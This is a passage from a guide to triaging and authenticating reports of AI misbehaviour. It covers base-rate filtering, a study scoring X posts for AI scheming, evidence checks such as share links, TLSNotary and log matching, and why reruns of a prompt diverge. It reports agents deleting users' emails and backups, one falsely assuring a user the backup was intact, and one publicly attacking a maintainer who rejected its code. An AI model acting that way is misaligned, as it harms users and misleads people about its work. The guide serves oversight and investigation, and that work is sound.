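Suppose the staff, or a language model they use, can recognize 90% of valid reports and 90% of invalid ones. The reliability of the reports that pass then depends on the base rate, which is the share of all incoming reports that are valid. The table shows the results for 1,000 reports at roughly curl's lowest and highest base rates.

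| | 5% valid | 15% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports received | 50 | 150 |
| Valid reports that pass | 45 | 135 |
| Invalid reports that pass | 95 | 85 |
| Share of passing reports that are valid | 32% | 61% |

If 5% of reports are valid and a filter judges about 90% of reports correctly, two thirds of the reports that pass are still invalid. Out of 1,000 reports, the filter passes about 95 of the 950 invalid ones and almost all of the 50 valid ones.

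Getting better at spotting valid reports would hardly help. If the filter passed 99% of valid reports instead of 90%, the share of passed reports that are valid would rise only from 32% to 34%. If it stopped 99% of invalid reports instead, that share would rise to 83%. Adding a second check as accurate as the original filter would raise it to 81%, provided the two made their mistakes independently. But two reviewers who are both impressed by a tidy screenshot would tend to pass the same forgeries.

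A higher share of valid reports also means more work. At 15% valid, 220 reports pass instead of 140, and more of them need a full investigation. Roughly the same thing happened to curl in spring 2026, though the total number of reports was also rising.

A new channel does not know what share of its reports are valid, and using curl's rate would be a guess. It can estimate its own rate by investigating a random sample of all the reports it receives, including those that look hopeless. If 5 out of 100 sampled reports prove valid, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. That range is wide, but it is enough for the staff to conclude that most of the reports they receive are wrong.

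### Sorting 3.4 million posts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London have tried sorting reports on a far larger scale. They searched for reports instead of waiting for people to send them. For the five months from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026, they collected 3,391,950 posts on X that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation.

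A cheap language model read all the posts, with instructions to keep anything borderline, and discarded 94.6%, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, then read each remaining post and its screenshots and scored it from 0 to 9. 895 posts scored 5 or more. The researchers then merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

| Score | What the post has to show | Incidents |
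|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Nothing relevant, or an ordinary error or misuse by the user | Not counted |
| 2 | A claim with no evidence | Not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | A transcript or screenshot that looks more like misalignment or concealment than a mistake, with partial evidence, minor behavior or doubts about credibility | 516 |
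| 6 | Strong evidence of behavior that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a skeptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | The same, with more severe or more strategic behavior | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, covert, strategic behavior | 0 |

Almost three quarters of the incidents only just met the threshold. Setting it at 6 would have reduced the total to 182. The only incident that scored 8 had support from outside the original post. An AI agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a blog post attacking the maintainer who rejected it. The maintainer wrote about the episode himself, and the agent's owner later released the agent's instructions, which did not ask for such an attack.

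Merging duplicates mattered a great deal because one story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The researchers grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, and reviewed the larger groups individually. Even after merging, five posts about the coding service Replit count as five incidents, although the paper's descriptions suggest two events and a roundup of several agents' mistakes.

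To test the scoring, the researchers chose 52 posts, some with examples of each behavior and some with none. Two human experts scored them, and so did nine language models, three times each. The measure of agreement was the quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ(i − j)² E(i, j)

Here O(i, j) is the share of posts that one rater scored i and the other scored j, and E(i, j) is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater used each score. The formula squares the difference between the two scores, so a disagreement of four points counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

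The two humans agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models, agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This does not make the model a better judge than the humans, because a consensus is easier to agree with than one person. The consensus was usually the average of the two scores, which smooths out some of each person's quirks.

Agreement between raters does not show that the posts were true, either. The humans and the model looked at the same posts and images, so they could all have given a well-forged screenshot a 7, which would have raised the kappa.

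The test was also too small, because genuine incidents were so rare in the full collection. If the scoring model wrongly gave a 5 or more to one in every 400 of the 183,420 posts, it would produce about 460 false incidents, about half of the 895. A test of 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low, since even a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of about 5%.

To guard against fakes, the researchers told the scoring model to exclude jokes, memes, scams and advertising, and to mark down posts where the context was unclear or the user might have prompted the behavior. When unsure between two scores, the model had to choose the lower, and when unsure whether something was scheming or an ordinary error, it had to assume an error. A post without a transcript was supposed to score 0, but at least one got through with what looked like a genuine email exchange instead.

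These rules remove clumsy fakes and careless claims. They can't do much about a careful forger, who would avoid jokes, supply the context and keep the story modest.

The study is open to criticism because it counts unverified stories, and the researchers concede that some may be fake, exaggerated or misread. They reply that the data can still reveal trends and suggest what to investigate. They compare it to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines without anyone guaranteeing that each report is right. The comparison supports treating a sudden cluster of reports about one drug, or one coding agent, as a good reason to look closer, but it does not justify treating any single report as established. Anyone who cites 698 confirmed cases of scheming is claiming more than the researchers do.

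Even the trend is hard to interpret. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. The researchers think this may reflect a real increase in bad behavior, but say that more people may also have been using agents or getting better at documenting what went wrong. They searched only X, where technology workers are overrepresented. They caution that incompetence could explain many of the worst losses, such as deleted databases, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behavior.

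For a reporting channel, the most useful result is that two models could cut more than three million posts to a number that people can read. But the channel's staff shouldn't let a model close reports that no person has read. In the 5% example above, the filter rejects 860 reports, 5 of which are valid. Reading 100 of the rejected reports at random would find at least one of those five a little under half the time, so the staff would have to keep sampling to learn what valid reports the filter was rejecting.

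### A triage rule

The X study's scale would be a poor way to sort incoming reports because it combines the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the behavior in one score. A post can score 5 for solid evidence of something minor or for partial evidence of something worse, while a claim of very dangerous behavior without any evidence scores at most 2. That suits researchers who want a clean collection, but a reporting channel that discarded everything below 5 would lose the reports that most need a follow-up question.

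It is better to rate a report's severity and checkability separately. Severity is how bad things would be if the report were true. Checkability is whether staff can name a test, file or record that would settle the main claim, and can realistically run or obtain it soon. A report can look convincing without being checkable. For example, a dramatic screenshot may give staff nothing to check, whereas they may be able to settle the claim in an afternoon if they have a dull log with a session identifier.

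| | Checkable now | Thin |
|---|---|---|
| **Grave if true** | Investigate immediately | Hold open, ask for the missing evidence and look for matching reports |
| **Minor if true** | Check in batches | Record it and tell the reporter what would reopen it |

A grave report with little evidence is worth holding because following it up takes so little time. Asking the reporter for the log takes ten minutes, whereas a full investigation might take 40 hours and still fail for lack of evidence. The follow-up can be worthwhile even if the report is probably false. Suppose one report has a 5% chance of being true and would mean harm of 100 on some scale, while another has an 80% chance and would mean harm of 1. The first has about six times the expected harm of the second (5 against 0.8).

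When staff hold a report, they send the first questions at once, ask the reporter to preserve the evidence, and set a date to review the report again. They can also ask the developer to keep the relevant logs, if doing so won't expose the reporter. They publish nothing in the meantime. If no answer comes, they keep the report on file as unresolved and can reopen it if a later report gives the same details. They must then check that the later report is independent, since many people may be repeating one story.

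People can exploit this rule by making every report sound catastrophic. Even honest reporters often exaggerate, and Stenberg finds it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a flaw. The staff should judge severity from what the model reportedly did and what it had access to, not from how alarming the report sounds. They should also stop after a round or two of questions on a thin report unless new evidence arrives.

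Some reporters will object to how their report is classified. In February 2026, one reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes, after curl refused to classify a bug as a vulnerability. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and sided with the project in June. Stenberg could answer each time by linking to the original discussion. The people running an anonymous channel can't publish their discussions so freely, but if they write down the reason for each decision, a second person can review the decision without starting again.

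The backup report falls somewhere in the middle of the table. Losing a backup is serious for the user but not a catastrophe, unless the same agent has access to much more important backups. The partial log makes the claim easier to check than a story alone, and the user may have the rest of the log. Someone should send the user the follow-up questions today, but the report doesn't need a full investigation yet.

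## Checking that the evidence is authentic

After triage, the staff have to find out whether the evidence is what the reporter says it is. It may be a photograph, an internal document or a transcript, and AI tools can now fake all three in minutes.

### The delivery-app hoax

On January 2, 2026, an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer accused an unnamed food delivery company of cheating its drivers. One claim was that the company gave each driver a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from the most desperate. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, contacted the user and asked for proof of employment.

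The user sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge. The next morning he sent an 18-page document about the scoring system, dated October 2024 and marked "Confidential" on every page. It was full of charts and formulas, and Newton admits it fooled him at first.

Several checks then exposed the hoax. Newton asked whether any current or former coworkers could help him understand the document, and the user replied, "Not really." Newton uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect SynthID, a watermark that Google's tools hide in the images they produce. Gemini answered, "Most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI." When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user said goodbye and later deleted his account on the messaging app Signal.

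A former engineer at a ridesharing company found mistakes in the document. He said such companies run experiments and describe the results in narrowly focused papers, and they don't put sinister plans in writing. This document supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including some unrelated to its supposed subject. Newton and other readers also noticed that the post was in much better English than the user's later messages.

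A more careful forger could have passed most of these checks. An image from a generator that adds no watermark would have passed the Gemini test, so passing it is weak evidence that an image is real. A positive result is not quite conclusive either, because Gemini's answer doesn't separate edited images from generated ones. An employee who used a Google tool to blur the name on a real badge might get the same answer.

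The forger could also have used one AI model to write every message in the same style, as honest reporters may do. The engineer might have found nothing wrong with a dull three-page document that supported only one of the accusations.

The request for a colleague is harder to satisfy with a forgery, but many honest insiders would also refuse it. Suppose 95% of forgers and 70% of real insiders would refuse. If the estimated chance of forgery was 50% before asking, a refusal should raise it only to about 58% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70)).

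Jones (2026) reports in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that AI detectors and contact with Uber helped expose the scheme. Neither method would help much with a report about an AI model. A genuine transcript should contain AI-written text, so a detector that flags such text doesn't show that the transcript is fake. It doesn't show that the transcript is genuine either, because a forger can ask the accused model to write the damning lines. A denial from the accused company is also weak evidence, because companies deny true reports as well as false ones.

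Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found the document highly credible because it would have taken so long to produce. That reasoning no longer works, since a model can write 18 technical pages in minutes. Technical detail may help a forger if the reader lacks the expertise to recognize it as nonsense.

Several newsrooms that receive the same file from one person still have only one source. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes another journalist, Alex Schultz, who also exchanged messages with the hoaxer and reported that the hoaxer was sending the document to journalists. It is better for staff to look for details they can compare with something the person making the report does not control, such as a page on the developer's own website.

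### What each kind of transcript evidence proves

A person using a chatbot in a browser can change the words on the page with the browser's built-in tools before taking a screenshot. The table ranks the evidence for a transcript from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The reporter has an image of the text | The reporter edited the page or the image |
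| Copied log | The reporter has a detailed record that staff can check for contradictions | The reporter edited the file or had a model write it |
| Recorded session (a video or saved network traffic) | The reporter has a continuous record, which takes more work to fake | The reporter altered the page while filming, or rewrote the traffic |
| Share page on the developer's website | The developer's server holds this text as part of a conversation | Context is missing, or the reporter staged the scene |
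| Cryptographic proof of a web session | The website sent this text while a witness took part in the connection | The witness lied, context is missing, or the reporter staged the scene |
| Match in the developer's logs | The model produced this text, usually with a record of what came before | The developer is mistaken or dishonest, or the reporter staged the scene |

A share page and a web-session proof are about equally good evidence of where the text came from, but the proof ranks higher because it can also cover pages without a share button, such as the reporter's settings.

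Matching a transcript to the developer's logs is the strongest check because the developer can see instructions that the reporter left out. Since the developer is also the accused party, the staff can be confident that an embarrassing transcript is genuine if the developer confirms it. A denial is less conclusive. A developer that reports no match may have deleted the record, searched the wrong product or lied, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

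### Share links and hidden context

Many chatbots let a user publish a conversation at a web address on the developer's site. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider these share links highly reliable because they "cannot be doctored or faked". That is nearly true of the text itself, because when the staff open the link, the page loads from the developer's server and the reporter cannot alter the words on the way.

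The staff have to check that the address is real. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* tells readers to confirm that a link uses the chatgpt.com domain, since anyone can copy the page onto a similar-looking domain. The staff should also open the link themselves, because a screenshot of a share page can be faked.

Missing context is a bigger problem. A ChatGPT link can now contain a single response instead of the whole conversation, so the staff may see a disturbing answer without the question. A link from a personal account shows the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link. The user can later change what the link shows or delete it, so the staff should save a dated copy the first time they open it. Only members of a company workspace can open links created there, so the staff may be unable to open them.

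Even a complete conversation may not show what caused an answer. ChatGPT can draw on remembered facts, past chats, files, connected email and custom instructions (standing instructions the user writes). According to OpenAI's help page on memory, a list of sources may appear below a personalized answer. The list may be incomplete, and shared links leave out the memory sources.

A reporter could exploit this by adding a custom instruction that tells ChatGPT to answer any question about being switched off as a terrified prisoner would. The reporter then asks, "How do you feel about updates?" and shares the conversation. Every word on the page is genuine, but readers can't see the instruction. An honest reporter could mislead the staff in the same way by forgetting an instruction they wrote months earlier.

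The staff should ask what custom instructions and memories were active at the time of the reported behavior, because the reporter may have changed them since. According to OpenAI, a user's data export includes custom instructions, and changes to them affect only future conversations. But the reporter can edit the exported file before sending it. The file may also contain years of private chats, so it is safer to ask only for the relevant part.

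Shared conversations omit the user's name by default, although OpenAI warns that some older versions may display it. This hides the reporter from readers but probably not from OpenAI. The data export lists each shared link with the identifier of the original conversation, so the company evidently keeps a record connecting the two.

### Proving what a website sent

Some tools can prove that a website sent a particular text even if the site has no share button. They work with TLS, the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website.

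When a TLS connection opens, the website presents a certificate that proves its identity, and the two sides agree on secret keys. They use the keys to encrypt each message and attach a tag that lets the recipient detect any alteration. But the website does not sign the text, and both sides have the same keys, so the user can also create a valid tag for a message the website never sent. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that a session a user records alone is therefore no more convincing than a screenshot.

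TLSNotary is an open-source tool from a research lab at the Ethereum Foundation. It adds a witness to the connection while the connection is open. In its standard mode, it works like this:

1. The reporter's software and the witness's software set up the connection to the website together. Neither has the full key, so the reporter can't create valid tags alone.
2. The reporter requests a page, such as a stored conversation. The website sees an ordinary visitor, and the witness can't read the page.
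3. The reporter's software makes a cryptographic commitment to the data it received. This is like sealing the data in an envelope, because any later change would be detectable.
4. The reporter chooses which parts to reveal. The software supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the revealed parts match the sealed data without exposing the rest.
5. The witness checks the website's certificate and the proof. If other people need to rely on the result, a witness acting as a notary signs a statement for them.

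The reporter can't add a witness to a session that has ended. But if the website still stores the conversation, the reporter can open it again in a new session with a witness present.

A channel that acts as the witness doesn't have to trust anyone else, but everyone outside the session has to trust the channel, because the proof doesn't rule out that a dishonest witness helped the reporter invent the whole exchange. Requiring signed statements from several independent notaries reduces this risk.

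The Ethereum project IPTF points out that if a website sends false data, the proof will still be valid. For reports of AI misbehavior, missing context is a bigger problem than false data, since a developer has little reason to invent misconduct by its own model, but a reporter can hide parts of the page. The staff should therefore insist on seeing the whole conversation, though they still won't see any instructions stored elsewhere.

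A proof can capture more context when the reporter uses a model through its programming interface, because the request often contains the system prompt and the whole conversation so far, and the proof can cover both the request and the reply. But the reporter writes the request and can make up the model's earlier replies in it, so the proof authenticates only the final reply.

Speed is no longer the main obstacle to a reporter using TLSNotary. *Proxy mode benchmarks* (TLSNotary, 2026) reports that a small request and reply took about 5 to 16 seconds in a browser in standard mode, depending on the connection. Before the session starts, the reporter's computer must also upload about 30 MB, which takes around 52 seconds on a slow 5 megabit-per-second connection.

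A faster option, proxy mode, takes under about 2 seconds for the same exchange. The witness connects to the website and passes encrypted traffic between it and the user. According to TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026), this assumes that no attacker can redirect the connection between the witness and the website. The website also sees the witness's network address instead of the user's. If the witness is a known reporting channel, the developer may notice someone opening a customer's account from the channel's address. A reporter who wants to stay anonymous should use the standard mode.

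TLSNotary released its first beta in November 2026 and has not yet had a general release. Its introduction lists support for TLS 1.2 but not the newer TLS 1.3, so the software won't work with a website that accepts only TLS 1.3. The browser extension relies on plugins for particular tasks, and someone would have to write one for the chatbot in question.

Few reporters could manage this alone, but a channel with an engineer could run the witness software, prepare a plugin for each major chatbot and arrange a time with the reporter through the anonymous mailbox. This would be worth doing for a serious report when the chatbot offers no share link.

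### When the developer searches its own logs

A developer can often search its logs to determine whether its model produced a text, but the same search can identify the user. OpenAI did both in 2024 when it investigated the fake Russian propaganda error message. It concluded that the message could not have come from its models, but found that they had produced earlier posts by the same X user. It banned an account that probably originated in the United States. A developer could trace an honest reporter's posts to an account in the same way.

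Investigators have already used a transcript to find a person. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. A suspect in a child exploitation case had told an undercover agent about his ChatGPT prompts and the replies. The government did not know who he was, so it asked OpenAI for the account that had entered a specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy responses. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data. Pfefferkorn thinks a false match was highly unlikely because the text was so specific.

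A long, exact transcript is easier for the developer to find in its records, but a match can also reveal who reported it. Shortening the transcript protects the reporter but weakens the evidence. Suppose a developer has stored a billion answers and the sentence "I checked, and the backup is intact" appears in one in five million of them. A search would find about 200 matches, which would prove almost nothing because they would be there even if the report were false. A 300-word answer might match only one record, which would confirm the transcript and identify the account.

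Sending the developer a hash of the text instead of the text itself can still expose the reporter's account, because the developer can hash its stored answers, look for a match and find the account. The hash keeps the text secret if there is no match. But changing a single space changes the hash, so an honest reporter who copied the text imperfectly would fail the test.

The staff could hide the reporter's excerpt among 49 from volunteers, so that the developer finds 50 accounts and can't tell which is the reporter's. The volunteers' excerpts have to come from real conversations, because the developer would find no match for invented ones. They also have to show similar misbehavior, or the reporter's will stand out. Few channels could collect such a set, and sending 50 real reports together instead would expose all 50 reporters.

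The developer could instead give the channel a large set of conversations to search. This would hide the reporter's text from the developer but expose other users' conversations. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected on privacy grounds to a demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. It would probably object to a similar request from a reporting channel.

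An intermediary protects the reporter's identity only if it can search the developer's logs without showing the developer what it is looking for. A lawyer who forwards the transcript hides the reporter's name from the channel, but the developer can still find the account by searching its logs for the transcript. An independent auditor with access to the logs could run the search and return only "match" or "no match". The developer would have to agree to this in advance and promise not to monitor the auditor's searches.

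Since none of these methods is both easy and safe, the staff should get the reporter's consent before sending any exact text to a developer. They should explain that a match will probably reveal the account, and ask whether the account is connected to a real name, a payment card or an employer. A customer with a complaint may accept that risk, while an employee who copied the text from an internal system may lose their job.

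The developer may also be legally required to get the user's permission before showing the channel what it found. The US Stored Communications Act generally bars service providers from disclosing the contents of messages to outsiders without consent, and it may apply to chatbot conversations. Stanford CIS (2026) notes that a federal agent's affidavit appeared to treat ChatGPT prompts and responses as communications covered by the Act.

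Some reports need more than a match, and a later section covers full log investigations. When a match is enough, it makes sense to try the share page and other less revealing checks first.

### Leaked documents and their fingerprints

Insiders may send internal documents instead of transcripts, and asking the company to confirm a document is risky too. A company can give each employee a slightly different copy, with a changed word, altered spacing or an invisible mark. If the channel sends the company an exact copy, the company may learn who leaked it without saying whether the document is real.

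Companies can also look for leakers without using such marks. OpenAI has reportedly done this by searching internal messages with a custom version of ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* says it is unclear whether the company has caught anyone this way.

The staff should keep the original file to themselves and ask the company about its contents in their own words. For example, they could ask whether a model scored lower on chemistry tests when it expected a high score to bring restrictions. Rewording removes any marks in the original text that could identify the reporter, but it doesn't protect the reporter if only three people know the fact.

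Staff can also make their own fingerprint of each file by calculating its hash when it arrives. If someone later accuses them of changing the file, they can show that the hash is still the same. A matching hash doesn't show whether the file was genuine when they received it.

Emails are easier to authenticate than most documents because many mail servers add a digital signature using a standard called DKIM. A valid signature shows that the message passed through the organization's mail server and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The staff need the original email file to check the signature, not a printout or forwarded copy. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (2026) describes a way to prove facts about a signed email without revealing the whole message.

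One genuine email does not prove that the rest of a leak is genuine. Platformer says that when Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in 2017, it mixed real ones with fakes, and the real ones made the fakes more believable.

### Proving employment without giving a name

The delivery hoaxer's badge was supposed to prove that he worked for the company. Insiders can now prove where they work more reliably, without revealing their names. Nora Trapp, an engineer at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, describes three prototypes that the lab built with Psst, the nonprofit that stores workers' disclosures.

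Large organizations often use known blocks of internet addresses, so a server can check that someone is connecting from a company's network and issue a signed token to prove it. The system routes the connection through a large web service so that it looks to the employer like a visit to an ordinary website. The token shows only that someone used the network, and that person could be a visitor or contractor. Small companies may not have recognizable addresses. The method is also dangerous on a work laptop, where the employer may have software that records more than network traffic.

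**A verified work email on LinkedIn.** The insider uses TLSNotary to prove that LinkedIn has verified their email address at the company, while hiding their name and the rest of the address. Former employees can do this too, if they verified the address before they left. According to TLSNotary, a proof made without a second party can't convince anyone, so whoever receives the proof has to act as that second party or trust someone who did. Trapp, however, writes that the process takes place entirely on the user's device.

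The tool generates a random grocery list, which the insider emails from a work address to a personal one. The insider then uploads the email, and the server checks the company's DKIM signature and confirms that the list is the one it generated. Because the list is random, people can't pass the check with an old email they received from an employee. The employer sees only a grocery list, but it may keep a copy and could search for such lists if it learned how the tool works. The insider also has to trust the server with their work address, which appears in the uploaded email.

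Generating the proof on the insider's own device avoids that last problem, because the email address never has to leave the device. *StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025) describes an app that uses the signed token Google issues when someone signs in with a work account. The app puts a hash of the user's message into the token. It then proves that Google signed the token and that the email address belongs to the company, without revealing the user's name or full address. This works only if the company uses Google accounts, and its administrators may be able to see which outside apps employees have signed in to.

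Any of these methods would have tested the delivery hoaxer better than a photo of a badge. But they prove only a connection to the company, and a real employee can still forge a document or misunderstand a test. They also make the reporter easier to identify, especially if the report describes an evaluation that only six people ran.

The Harvard lab also built a system that keeps reports encrypted until someone else submits one about the same company and issue. This protects people who are afraid to be the first to speak. But a matching label such as "AI safety" doesn't mean the reports agree, and an urgent warning could go unread until a second report arrives. Someone who has seen a model do something dangerous should also send the report to a channel where someone will read it immediately.

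### Testing the backup evidence

The evidence for the backup report is a screenshot and part of a copied log, two of the weakest kinds. The user could have typed the agent's assurance into a page before taking the screenshot, or added the delete command to the log in a text editor. The file gives the staff more to examine, but it is not yet good evidence that the agent did anything.

The staff can start with checks that don't reveal the user to the developer. They can ask for the original log, starting from its first entry, and compare its version name, time format and tool calls with those in a log from their own copy of the agent. A mismatch would be a reason for suspicion, but a match would rule out only a careless forger, since anyone can run the agent and edit a real log.

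The next step is to look for a record from a different program. If the backup was in a cloud storage account, the provider's activity page may still list the deletion. The user could open that page while the channel's staff watch, or at least send them the record. If it shows that the backup disappeared at 3:14 p.m., for example, the staff could compare that time with the log. The record would not show whether the agent or the user deleted the backup.

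A coding agent that runs on the user's computer may not offer a share link. If the developer's website stores the session, the user could reopen it with the channel as a witness. Otherwise a web-session proof is no longer possible, because nobody witnessed the original connection.

That leaves the developer's logs, which could confirm the delete command, the assurance and perhaps the instruction to leave the backups alone. The staff should ask the user for permission before sending the session identifier or any exact text. If the user reached the agent through another company's code editor, the model's developer may see only that company's account, and the staff may also need the editor company's records. If the user refuses, the staff should record the transcript as unauthenticated rather than fake, and continue with the checks that don't need the developer's help.

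## Why the same prompt gives different answers

An investigator who believes the backup transcript is genuine will want to give the agent the same instructions and watch what it does. The agent may well leave the backup alone, but that wouldn't show that the user lied, because an agent's behavior depends partly on chance and partly on conditions that may have changed since.

### How a model picks each token

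The fragments of text that a model adds one at a time are called tokens. Their probabilities come from scores that the model computes for every possible next token:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the scores, and a high one reduces them.

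In a made-up example, an agent with a full disk is about to write the first word of its plan. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 70% for "archive", 25% for "ask" and 5% for "delete".

| Temperature | "archive" | "ask" | "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula doesn't work at temperature 0, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

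Testers often lower the temperature to get steadier results, but this can make a true report look false. In the example, halving the temperature makes "delete" about eleven times rarer, and setting it to zero removes the word. It is better to use the reporter's temperature.

The model computes each new token from all the text so far, so one different token can change everything that follows. Even a small chance of a difference at each step adds up over a long answer. If two runs had a 99.5% chance of picking the same token at each step, they would have only a 0.7% chance of matching on all of the first 1,000 tokens (0.995 to the power of 1,000).

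When an agent generates a token, that token can become part of a command. If the command starts with "ask", the agent stops and waits for the user, but if it starts with "delete", the agent may remove a folder, and every later step then runs without that folder.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

On most servers, rounding can make the same prompt give different answers even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw.

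Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,230 and rounds 1,238 to 1,240.

Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format whose rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, which add up to either 1 or about 1.008.

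The order of addition changes because a server handles requests from many users together in a batch. The programs on its graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into pieces, and the split depends partly on the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, made widely known the explanation that a model's answer can depend on the other requests its server is handling. The lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical results down to the bit, which is evidence against the common view that answers vary because the processor's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give the same answers twice, but a user can't arrange this because the other requests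 come from other users.

A rounding error changes the text only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one case that Yuan and colleagues examined, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware setup, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers diverged at that word.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which it added numbers, all 1,000 answers were identical.

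The modified software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard version took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests. The first modified version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

Yuan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) also measured the effect of hardware. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 setups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four), and three batch sizes. On a set of 30 competition math problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model (a model that writes out long working before it answers) had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. The length of its answer to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. For a model of similar size that doesn't write out long working, accuracy varied by less than 2 points and answer length by about 200 tokens.

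The 9-point figure sounds worse than it is because the test had only 30 problems, so each answer was worth more than 3 points. On a larger set of 500 problems, the reasoning model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, although more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere in their wording. Switching to a more precise 32-bit format cut that share to 2.2% but doubled the memory and time needed.

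In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school math problems (2.5%). An investigator should therefore look for the same behavior rather than the same words. If the agent deletes the backup again but words its assurance differently, the rerun supports the report. A difference from the transcript as early as the second sentence is not evidence of forgery.

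### Deterministic servers in late 2026

People who run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, can now choose a deterministic mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes such a mode in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The mode is still in beta, and the project has tested it on models that include DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode in SGLang, a rival program. Both modes also work above temperature zero if the tester sets a seed, a number that determines the random draws. The tester can then repeat an answer by reusing its seed, or get a fresh draw by changing it.

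These modes don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the models' scores bit by bit while changing the batch size, the way the server divided up the prompt, and its reuse of stored calculations. They tested two configurations of each program. With one Llama model, three of the four configurations passed every test, but with a Gemma model, all four failed some comparisons in every category. The researchers' own server software, Vosti, produced identical scores in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Different scores don't always produce different text, but a tester who relies on exact repetition should check it on the model being tested.

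The slowdown from deterministic inference depends heavily on the model and hardware. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for the first version of SGLang's deterministic mode. On larger models spread over several GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that the two programs' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal serving. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

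Operators of commercial servers have another reason to leave such modes off. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a server was handling ten ordinary requests when an eleventh arrived that required a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and throughput fell by 56%.

Outsiders have much less control over the leading closed models. OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature that model allows, so a tester and a reporter who both used Fable 5 at least had the same temperature. Some older OpenAI models accept a seed and return a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the server's current configuration. But Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that answers can vary even when the seed and the fingerprint both match.

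A deterministic mode can't reproduce a run that happened without it. Qin and colleagues point out that even the company operating an ordinary server can't reproduce a request without the same load and stored calculations it originally ran with. Repeating a prompt with the same seed also doesn't help find rare behavior. A tester may get the same harmless answer 1,000 times, and needs many different seeds to see what else the model does.

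### Changes that are not random

Everything described so far can happen while the model and its surroundings stay the same. If either has changed, the tester may never reproduce the behavior, however many times they try.

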